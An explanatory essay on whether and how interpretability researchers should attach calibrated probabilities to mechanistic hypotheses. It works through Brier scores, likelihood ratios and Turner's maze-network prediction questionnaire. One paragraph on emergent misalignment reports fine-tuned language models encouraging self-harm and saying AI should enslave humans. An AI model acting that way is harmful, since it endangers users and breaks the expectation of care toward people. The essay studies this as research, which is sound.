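# Stating calibrated probabilities for hypotheses in exploratory interpretability research

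## Mechanistic hypotheses, credences and calibration

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs, and what each part contributes. Developers design the training process but not the resulting computation, so researchers have to work it out afterwards by inspection and experiment. They form hypotheses all the time, often from scattered evidence. Some assign each hypothesis a probability, such as 70% that a certain layer holds the position of an object in a maze. Others think the number adds nothing, or that it misdescribes what they believe.

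Mechanistic hypotheses have recently moved closer to practical decisions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to work directly useful for AI safety. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's new work includes investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved, and the findings often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. A tentative hypothesis about a mechanism may therefore end up in an incident report, whose readers need to be able to tell how tentative it was.

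### What the hypotheses are about

A network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, that the next layer takes in. A *feature* is a unit of meaning within the activations, such as a pattern that appears when the input has to do with Texas or with a particular rhyme. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a *circuit* as a set of features together with the weights, or learned connection strengths, that link them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, acknowledge that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

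Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so features do not correspond neatly to single neurons. A common explanation is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network used to separate these features. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item is one feature. The rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, run on activations rewritten with a dictionary of 16 million items, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

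A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to models that encode linguistic properties their task did not require.

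*Patching* comes closer to showing what the model uses, because it replaces some activations with others and measures the effect. Bereska and Gavves explain the standard procedure with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model normally completes with "Paris", but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation was sufficient to carry the location. Patching in the opposite direction, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, shows whether the Colosseum activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Neither version tests what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

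A *mechanistic hypothesis* is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. If the two-step hypothesis is right, swapping the intermediate "Texas" for another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features, activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and got "Sacramento". They concluded that the model does take two steps here, but that a shortcut also operates alongside them.

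### Exploratory and confirmatory work

The California swap followed the pattern of *confirmatory* research, in which researchers derive a prediction from a hypothesis and then test it. *Exploratory* research comes before anyone has fixed the hypotheses, and aims to find out what there is to explain. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, distinguishes the two by what the researcher can write down. An exploratory project may start from a vague question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers tune it for chat. Testing begins once the researcher has a claim specific enough to say what evidence would show it true or false, for example that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn.

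Exploration produces far more hypotheses than it can support, partly because looking for patterns takes little effort. Nanda sensibly recommends running many quick experiments and plotting the results in many different ways, but with enough plots, some pattern will suggest a story by chance. Researchers often label a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in the activations. In one study they cite, human annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. An observation that prompted a hypothesis also cannot serve as an independent test of it, because the researcher built the hypothesis to fit that observation.

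Careful researchers' first guesses can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how their model finishes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, and intervening at that point changed the final word. They found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because their tool missed some. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample.

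Other interpretations last for years before anyone questions them. The standard example of overlapping features is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire re-examined an early image-recognition model and now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the post is little more than a hunch. Until someone settles the dispute, the example is a poor basis for further claims.

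Sharkey and colleagues say that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has been common in the field. One remedy is a written warning, such as the one in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026). This bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team opens by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Stating a probability for a hypothesis is an attempt to give the same warning more precisely.

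### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. If someone gives 70% to a claim and it turns out false, that proves little about their judgment, because about three in ten such claims should be false. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many credences, which can be assessed for both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims given 70% should turn out true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

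A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely claims from unlikely ones. Suppose a team plans ten patching experiments, each testing the claim that patching a different component will change the model's answer on at least half of the test prompts. Six of the ten claims turn out to be true. Ana knows from earlier projects that about six in ten such patches work, so she assigns 60% to every claim. Her probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the team choose which experiment to run first. Ben studies the components and separates the claims he thinks are more likely from those he thinks are less likely. Carla assigns 70% to the six true claims and 60% to the four false ones. She separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the claims in the two groups came true 100% and 0% of the time.

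| Forecaster | Credences | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% on all ten claims | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| Ben | 80% on five claims (four true), 40% on five (two true) | Yes | Partly | 0.20 |
| Carla | 70% on the six true claims, 60% on the four false ones | No | Fully | 0.20 |

The last column holds the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between credences and outcomes:

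Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if that claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. Each of Ana's six true claims contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of her four false ones (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so her score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Anyone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so Ana does only slightly better than that. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. But Ben and Carla score almost the same for opposite reasons, and readers need the full list of credences to tell which of them needs to recalibrate and which needs to learn more about the components.

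Ten predictions are too few to establish anybody's calibration. If each claim independently had a 60% chance of coming true, exactly six of the ten would come true only about a quarter of the time, so Ana's perfect record is partly luck.

### What a number can be attached to

Before anyone can score a credence, somebody has to say what it is a credence in. Interpretability researchers attach numbers to three different objects, all of which appear in the Dallas example:

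- **The mechanism itself.** The model reaches "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas.
- **The result of a named experiment.** Swapping the Texas features for California features makes the model output "Sacramento".
- **What the researchers will conclude.** The team's paper will report two-step reasoning.

A researcher's credence in a mechanism should usually differ from her credence in the experimental result. Suppose that before the swap she has a credence of 60% in the mechanism. She expects "Sacramento" with probability 95% if the mechanism is real and 50% if it is not, because strong California features might push the model towards "Sacramento" whatever route it normally takes. Her credence in the experimental result should then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. If "Sacramento" does appear, her credence in the mechanism should rise to 0.57 / 0.77, or about 74%, which still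 leaves about one chance in four that the mechanism is something else.

Although the figures are invented, they describe a real gap. Hu and colleagues stress that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. The effect also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. When researchers disable attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later components partly compensate, so an important head can appear to matter little. Published papers tend not to discuss the gap. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random, and found none with a section on its identification assumptions, the assumptions under which the evidence would single out one causal explanation. They repeatedly found a validation measure used as causal support. A further audit by two human coders, on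 a sample of 30, found a similar pattern, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

A credence in what researchers will conclude differs from a credence in the mechanism itself because it is partly a forecast about people. It depends on how strict their standards are, which experiments they get round to, and how they word the result. Researchers can reach the predicted conclusion even if the mechanism is false. Such a forecast is easy to check, however, because one only has to read the paper.

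*Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* is a questionnaire from early 2023 by a researcher who writes as TurnTrout. It asked readers to state credences before the researcher's team published its findings on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. One item asked whether probes halfway through the network would recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy. Another asked whether the team "will conclude" that the network combines a part that pursues the cheese with a part that heads for the top-right corner. A third asked whether the network has a single goal that it plans towards "in some reasonable sense". One respondent gave the probe item 70% and answered the item about the team's conclusion with "conclude what you want". Asked about the rival hypothesis that the network has several goals which different situations activate, the same person wrote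 that it depends on the definition. A measurement is enough to settle the probe item, but people would have to agree on definitions before they could settle the items about goals.

### Three views of the practice

Some researchers think people should write down their credences before seeing the results, because a record guards against hindsight bias and shows them which results they found surprising. Others would keep the reasoning but drop the numbers. They would ask whether an observation is more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and adjust their opinion without stating a percentage. A more sceptical view is that mechanistic hypotheses don't fit a probability scale, because they are vague, can be partly true, as with the two routes to "Austin", and compete with explanations nobody has thought of yet. Evidence can help to answer several of the questions behind this disagreement,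 including whether precise numbers carry information that rough words lose and how well researchers predict experimental results. It is also unclear whether committing to a prediction disciplines exploration or narrows it too soon, and whether anyone can establish that a proposed mechanism was the true one firmly enough to score a credence in it.

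## The case for writing numbers down, and the maze-solving network

People who want credences on record mostly argue that numbers make it harder to reinterpret a prediction once the result is in. A researcher who wrote "likely" before an experiment can decide afterwards that she meant 60%, or that she half expected the opposite, but if she wrote 90% and was wrong, she has to explain why she was surprised. Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, said his team recorded predictions throughout its maze project for this reason, and to learn where it could tell in advance what would happen.

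Researchers are less likely to share null results, so readers come to expect any method they see in a paper to work. Turner promised to publish whatever the team found, and asked readers not to treat publication as evidence that a method worked. He also tried to make being wrong less embarrassing by saying that someone who predicts incorrectly shouldn't rank below someone who never predicted.

Numbers also reveal disagreements that words can hide. One person who answered Turner's questionnaire wrote that a single goal inside the network "would be surprising". Two others gave it a 10% probability, and another gave it 0.5%. Put into words, all four opinions might seem the same. But 10% means odds of one to nine and 0.5% means odds of one to 199, so the person at 0.5% would need evidence about twenty times as strong to be convinced as the people at 10% would.

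### Deciding what to try first

A more practical argument is that probabilities help researchers decide what to do next. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues this in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, for projects in which every step has to succeed. He used to begin with the easy steps, then had to discard that work when he hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one. Beginning with the hardest step isn't quite right either, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or slow to complete. Steinhardt advises starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

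Suppose an interpretability project has two steps, and the team must abandon it if either fails. Step A, building a large set of matched prompts, takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B, checking whether a suspected layer affects the model's answer, takes 2 days and succeeds 50% of the time.

- Starting with A costs 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 expected days.
- Starting with B costs 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 expected days.

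The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but if it is going to fail, the team usually finds out sooner by starting with B.

This calculation assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers steps that can fail at any moment, with the same risk in each minute of work. A step that takes time T and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of −ln(p)/T, and the step with the highest rate should go first. The rate is about 0.01 per day for A and 0.35 per day for B. When failures show up only at the end, one can rank the steps by (1 − p)/T, because swapping two neighbouring steps that break this ranking always saves time. This avoids comparing every possible order, which Steinhardt thought would be necessary once there were many steps.

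In this example, B should go first unless its chance of success is above 98%, so an estimate of "roughly even" is precise enough. Steinhardt gives an example where the choice is closer, with a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time and a 4-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The short task should go first if failures show up only at the end, and the long one if they can show up at any moment. But if failures show up only at the end, the better order saves just six minutes on average, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

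Steinhardt says that the numbers in his examples are made up, and in practice he sorts chances of success into broad buckets. He is better at estimating how long tasks take, with an average error of about 30%, because he writes down an estimate for each task and then logs the actual time. His argument is a good reason to state rough probabilities before choosing an experiment, but it gives little reason to debate whether a hypothesis deserves 60% or 65%.

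He also warns against reading too much into one failure. Someone who tries an idea once and fails may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out, so their credence in the idea itself should usually fall only a little. For example, a patching experiment that finds nothing in one layer gives little evidence about whether the mechanism exists somewhere else.

### The network and the questions

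Turner's team, which included Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, studied a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. It takes a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and by the end the mouse reached it in almost every run.

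In training, then, going to the cheese was nearly the same as going to the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it on the way to the top right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system competently pursues something its developers did not intend. The revealing mazes have a *decision square*, a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

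Turner posted the questionnaire after the first phase of experiments, so he already knew many of the results. He later told a reader that he had included some questions to avoid giving away what the team had found. For several questions, he asked for a credence at each of several thresholds. One was whether the team could patch activations so that the mouse found the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without much reducing how often it reached the corner. Another was whether they could send the mouse to chosen places by editing 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations by hand.

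Three credences had to add up to 100%: that the network had a single objective it planned towards, that it had several goals that different situations activated, and that it had "something else weirder".

Five people estimated the probability that the team would conclude the network combined at least two *sub-policies*, one pursuing the cheese and the other the top-right corner. Their estimates ranged from 60% to 85%. Four gave probabilities for the single objective, ranging from 0.5% to 80%. The person who gave 80% had been doing interpretability work on a network trained for a related game and expected this one to head straight for a single target.

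That person gave 85% to the two sub-policies. These answers could still be consistent, although they look odd together, because the 85% was only a forecast of what Turner's team would write. The respondent who answered "conclude what you want" also refused the other question about the team's conclusions, but gave numbers for most of the claims about the network itself.

### Scoring the answers

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer halfway through the network. The layer has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. In eleven of the channels, the positive activations tracked the cheese's location in the maze. When they set one activation in one of these channels to a large positive value, the mouse often went to the corresponding place.

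The team also computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and taking the difference in activations. Subtracting it often made the mouse behave as if the cheese were missing. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 81% to 3%, and the probability of turning towards the corner rose.

These findings make it possible to score some of the answers, though nobody fixed the scoring rules in advance.

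| Claim | Credences | Apparent outcome | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that there are at least two sub-policies | 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 85% | True | 0.11 |
| An obviously interpretable activation steers the mouse | 50%, 65%, 70%, 90%, 90% | True | 0.10 |
| Patching can make the mouse find the cheese 50% less often | 85%, 90%, 92% | True | 0.01 |
| Patching can make it find the cheese 70% less often | 80%, 80%, 85% | True | 0.03 |
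| Patching can make it find the cheese 90% less often | 50%, 66%, 70% | True | 0.15 |
| The network has a single objective that it plans towards | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 80% | False | 0.17 |

All the averages were better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. But six related claims about one network are not enough to show whether anyone was calibrated, and because five of the six were true, anyone who tends to say yes had an advantage.

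Several outcomes also required interpretation. The three patching claims are about how often the mouse finds the cheese, but the fall from 81% to 3% is in the probability of its first step at the fork. That is a relative drop of 96%, so it seems fair to count the claims up to 90% as true and leave the 99% claim open. For the sub-policy claim, the team decided that the network's goals were richer than a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", because in some mazes the mouse settled well short of the corner. They still thought it had goals of both kinds, which fits the questionnaire's wording of "at least two". Treating the team's correction as a rejection would change the claim's average score from 0.11 to 0.47.

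The claim about a single objective affects the scores most. Only two people answered all six items in the table. The one who gave this claim 10% has a Brier score of 0.06, much better than the 0.16 of the one who gave it 80%. Without that item, they score 0.070 and 0.067, so the gap depends on whether the network lacks a single objective "in some reasonable sense".

In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. They concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the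 context. If the mouse simply discounted delayed rewards, the number of steps to the cheese should affect its choice, but it is hard to see why straight-line distance would matter as well.

But the team had also described how one objective might produce the main pattern. The mouse would get more value the closer it was to the top right, get a fixed bonus for the cheese, discount the future and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The researchers doubted that such a model would match the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test. Until someone runs that test, a difference between two forecasters' scores on this item mostly reflects which description Turner's team preferred. The team had also started the project with *shard theory*, which holds that trained networks acquire many situation-dependent influences of this kind.

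The other two options for the network's goals are even harder to score. The respondent who gave 0.5% to the single objective gave 99% to "something else weirder", which leaves at most 0.5% for several context-dependent goals. The team described multiple overlapping goals that depend on straight-line distance, so the forecast was terrible if that description counts as several goals and nearly perfect if it counts as weird.

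### Why other answers have no score

The item about probes for the cheese's position seemed the easiest to settle because it needed only a measurement. Six people answered it, with credences from 60% to 80%. The team's first account of its results left the work on probes for later, and the paper does not settle the question either. The eleven channels make success seem likely, but they do not show how accurate the probes would be.

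The item about sending the mouse to chosen places required success in 75% of random mazes for "a range of" destinations. Mini and colleagues had plenty of results, but they measured the average probability of the moves that lead to each square instead of the success rate. Editing one activation worked best for targets near the route to the top right, and editing all eleven channels did only slightly better. Whether this counts as success depends on which destinations belong in the range, but nobody had specified these.

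One respondent wrote their own, more careful criteria. They gave 75% to the claim that the team would not find a way, by editing less than 10% of the activations, to get the mouse to cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When they asked for the figures after the results came out, Turner hadn't run the statistics but guessed a success rate of about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. If those guesses are accurate, the forecast was wrong about the first corner and right about the second, and the "or" in the claim makes it unclear how to score the forecast as a whole.

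Technically precise claims can also be hard to resolve. One question in an appendix was which distances affected the mouse's choice, controlling for the other distances on the list. One person gave 90% to the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square, and 92% to the same distance counted in steps. The straight-line claim held up well. The number of steps also predicted the mouse's choice in the expected direction on its own, but its effect reversed when Mini and colleagues put six distances into one regression. The team did not interpret the reversal because the distances are so closely correlated. The 92% forecast adds 0.006 to the forecaster's total before averaging if the claim is judged true, and 0.85 if it is judged false.

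Respondents spotted some of these problems in advance. The person who had refused to predict the team's conclusions gave two probabilities that an interpretable activation steers the mouse: 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, and 15% if the activation had to be near the network's output. After publication, a reader raised much the same ambiguity by asking why the team treated one of the cheese-tracking channels as part of the mouse's motivation and not as its information about where the cheese was. The two conditional answers were more useful than any single number between them because they showed exactly what the disagreement would be about.

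### What became of the team's own predictions

Turner promised to post the team's answers in a retrospective, which does not seem to have appeared. The team's account of its results mentions the questionnaire but gives no scores, and Turner told a reader that the team lacked answers to some of the questions. The public predictions are therefore easier to examine than the team's own.

Some of Turner's own predictions survive. He gave a 30% chance that the first thing he tried would produce a vector that attracted the mouse to the top-right corner, and it did. He also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work in at least 7 of 14 related networks trained on different mazes. It worked in nearly all of them, though one network never went out of its way for the cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove, and another result was ambiguous. The two predictions have an average Brier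 score of 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. Two predictions are far too few to judge him by.

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner also gave a 60% probability that similar vectors could quickly change a language model's tendencies without further training. He lowered this to 35% in early March, after several other vectors failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% five days later. Because he dated each estimate, readers can see which results changed it. Researchers later steered language models this way, and Turner came to call the conjecture his most successful prediction ever. The dated 60% supports his claim to have seen it early, but it is weaker evidence of skill because he singled out this prediction after learning the outcome.

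The project's best-known result has no recorded prediction. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive activations in one channel would move the mouse, but was too eager to find out and ran the experiment before writing down a credence. This is an easy mistake in exploratory work, because when a test takes a few minutes, stopping to write down a number can feel like the slowest part.

Writing numbers down also did not protect the team from its expectations. They had expected one goal involving the cheese and one involving the corner, so when the mouse stopped short of the corner, they dismissed those mazes as exceptions and only later recognised the mistake. In another case, a clear expectation did help. An early analysis found that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was further from the top-right region, the opposite of what the team had predicted. They reported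 their confusion, a reader warned them about correlated variables, and further analysis suggested that the effect was a statistical artefact.

### Predictions that depend on an assumption

One commenter on the questionnaire approved of recording predictions but suggested writing down what one expects both if an assumption holds and if it does not. Someone who knows only that a prediction failed can easily explain the failure away and keep their favorite assumptions.

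The work on the eleven channels shows what this would add. Mini and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's location. They replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the hypothesis were true, this should have made no difference when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. It changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of those cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. They concluded that the channels work mostly through the cheese's location, with a weak influence from something else. Moving the real cheese also steered the mouse better than editing the channels did, so the researchers had probably missed part of the mechanism.

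Suppose that, before seeing the 11% figure, a researcher had a 60% credence in the original hypothesis that the channels carry only the cheese's location. She had also written down a 90% chance that the figure would be below 5% if that hypothesis was true, and a 30% chance if the channels carried other information too. The 11% figure would then lower her credence to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 18%. She could still adopt the looser hypothesis that the channels *mainly* carry the location, but she would have to admit that she had changed her claim.

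Turner found the results on a related measure, the average change in the probabilities of all the moves, somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team then suggested that they might have picked channels with unusually large effects, and that the average might hide what mattered. They had some evidence for the first explanation, and both may be right. But without a record made beforehand, researchers have to work out what a hypothesis predicted after seeing the data, which makes it hard to know how much a result should count against it.

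### Asking people before publication

Turner ran a second round of public predictions before publishing results on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. This time most of the questions had a resolution rule, which was the team's "qualitative judgment". One respondent pointed out that their answers were therefore forecasts of how the author would resolve the questions rather than beliefs about the technique. Another gave 50% to the claim that the edits would be hard to make without substantially degrading the model, and said that a meaningful number would need specific benchmarks and thresholds. For this respondent, even the simple question of whether the technique would work for at least one vector depended partly on how long the team kept trying. They gave it 85%, but 70% if the team planned to stop after its first attempt.

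More recently, alignment researchers have surveyed experts to find out whether a result was foreseeable. The best example is a survey about *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Some of the models encouraged users to harm themselves or said that AI should enslave humans. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the finding, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team had run "a little survey" before publishing, asking people who didn't know the result to predict it. The respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no earlier theoretical argument for expecting this kind of generalisation.

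Later papers have used the survey itself as evidence. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites it as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls it a pre-registered survey of experts and cites it as evidence of how little anyone understands about what models learn from their training data. The survey makes it much harder to claim that the result was obvious all along. A survey like this also takes far less work than a questionnaire as long as Turner's.

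The survey is weaker evidence about how well experts predict experiments in general. The researchers already had a striking result when they asked for predictions, and teams are probably more likely to run a survey when they expect people to get the answer wrong. To measure foresight fairly, a laboratory would also have to collect predictions for its routine experiments, including those that turn out as everyone expected.

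## The case for weighing evidence without numbers

A researcher exploring a network may run dozens of small experiments in a day, and attaching a probability to each would take much of her time. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) calls it "generally overkill" to put explicit numbers on everything. He still finds it helpful to think in a Bayesian way, which means holding beliefs with varying confidence and revising them as evidence comes in. He recommends making a habit of asking whether an observation was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B.

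Nanda thinks that trying harder to be sceptical rarely works, because too little scepticism feels like ordinary research to the person doing it. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that a simple, boring explanation would fit the results and the researchers never tested it. A researcher who only checks whether a result fits her favourite hypothesis can easily overlook that explanation. She is less likely to overlook it if she has to name a rival hypothesis and ask how well the result fits that too. Nanda does use numbers himself, estimating that at least 50% of papers are basically useless for lack of scepticism.

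He is also fairly relaxed about being wrong for a while. In exploration, a false belief does little harm if the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to disprove it. Too much scepticism also causes problems, because a researcher who won't think through what an unproven hypothesis implies can't design a good test of it.

Being wrong for a while does little harm only if researchers later get feedback that can correct them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues therefore limit exploration, ideally to two weeks. They then look for an objective way to validate what they think they have learned, such as a prediction that could turn out false, and move on if they can't find one.

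### The likelihood ratio

Nanda's question has an exact form. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

If someone expresses her opinion as odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B, Bayes' rule says how to revise it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

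In an Anthropic experiment published in May 2026, for example, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a language model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the same word of the prompt, responded to text about green, and directly promoted green-related words. From these descriptions, a reader might conclude that both features helped produce the answer "Green".

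Suppose a researcher is studying the first of these features. Hypothesis A is that it helps to produce the answer, and B is that it is active but plays no part. Based on the descriptions, she puts the odds of A over B at 3 to 1, which gives A a probability of 75%. She then suppresses the feature, and the model still answers "Green". She thinks this had a 15% chance under A, because other features might make up for the loss. Under B she gives it 90% rather than 100%, because suppressing any feature can disturb a model. The likelihood ratio is 0.15 / 0.90, or 1/6, so her new odds are 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and her probability for A falls to 33%.

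Next she looks at which later features this one feeds into. They mostly handle hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. She judges this three times as likely under B, which brings the odds to 1/6 and her credence to 14%. That is probably too low, because multiplying the two ratios treats the observations as independent, and the feature's connections may be why suppressing it did nothing.

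In words, she might say that the unchanged answer is much more likely under B, that the connections are somewhat more likely under B, and that the feature probably doesn't produce the answer. This keeps the comparison with a rival and the direction of each change, and leads to the same conclusion. She can also still note that the descriptions fit both features equally well and so can't show which of them matters.

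Words don't convey precisely how strong the evidence is. "Much more likely under B" could mean three times or twenty times as likely, which would take a researcher who started at 75% for A down to 50% or 13%. There is also no rule for combining "much more likely" with "somewhat more likely". A worse problem is that "the result is much more likely under B" is easy to confuse with "B is much more likely". Someone who started at 95% for A and saw a result six times as likely under B would still be at 76% for A.

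But the researcher made up her figures, and it isn't obvious that they helped, since a researcher would have wanted to run the next experiment whether she put the probability at 33% or 14%. Goel and colleagues settled the matter with that experiment. If the first feature handles green as a colour code, suppressing it should affect the model's answer when the model needs the code. They asked for the hex value of green, and suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

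Researchers can sometimes estimate likelihood ratios by collecting cases and counting, rather than guessing. Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. In each group, suppressing only one feature would change the model's answer. A score of 0 means always ranking that feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promotes barely improved the score, to 0.446, while adding each feature's downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. The team chose features that looked alike, so descriptions are probably more informative in general. Still, a few hundred such cases would give the researcher in the example a better basis for her ratios than intuition.

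### Epistemic-status notes and graded evidence

Researchers can show how sure they are without numbers, for example with an *epistemic status* note, which states the author's confidence at the head of a post or section. Nanda used several in 2022, when he wrote up his work on *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. He had worked out how a small network uses trigonometric identities to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. In one note he said that he was confident in the experimental results but that extending them beyond toy models was more speculative. In another he warned that his explanation of grokking could "easily be totally wrong". A single credence for the whole write-up would have been meaningless, because the write-up mixed measurements with guesses.

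Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, graded their evidence claim by claim. An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and promotes whatever followed it last time. If a text has already mentioned "the cat sat", then at the next "cat" the head promotes "sat". The researchers suspected that such heads account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 models and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Then they summarised their strongest evidence in a table, which distinguished simplified models made only of attention layers from models that also have MLP layers, the usual design:

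| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Readers learn more from the word "correlational" than they would have from a credence of 65% in the bottom-right claim. They learn that induction heads and in-context learning might appear together in large models because of something else, and they get an idea of which experiment to run next. However, the grades describe the evidence, so they are closer to likelihood ratios than to credences. A claim that was implausible to begin with may still be improbable after medium evidence, and the table doesn't show how plausible the researchers initially found each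 claim.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran causal tests on 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new case to answer. Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left the top 2% of function vector heads intact. Many heads do some of both jobs, so earlier experiments had probably credited induction heads with effects that came from the function vector mechanism.

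The 2022 warning about confounding was therefore good. It is harder to say whether the hypothesis itself was wrong, because Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word or word fragment of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

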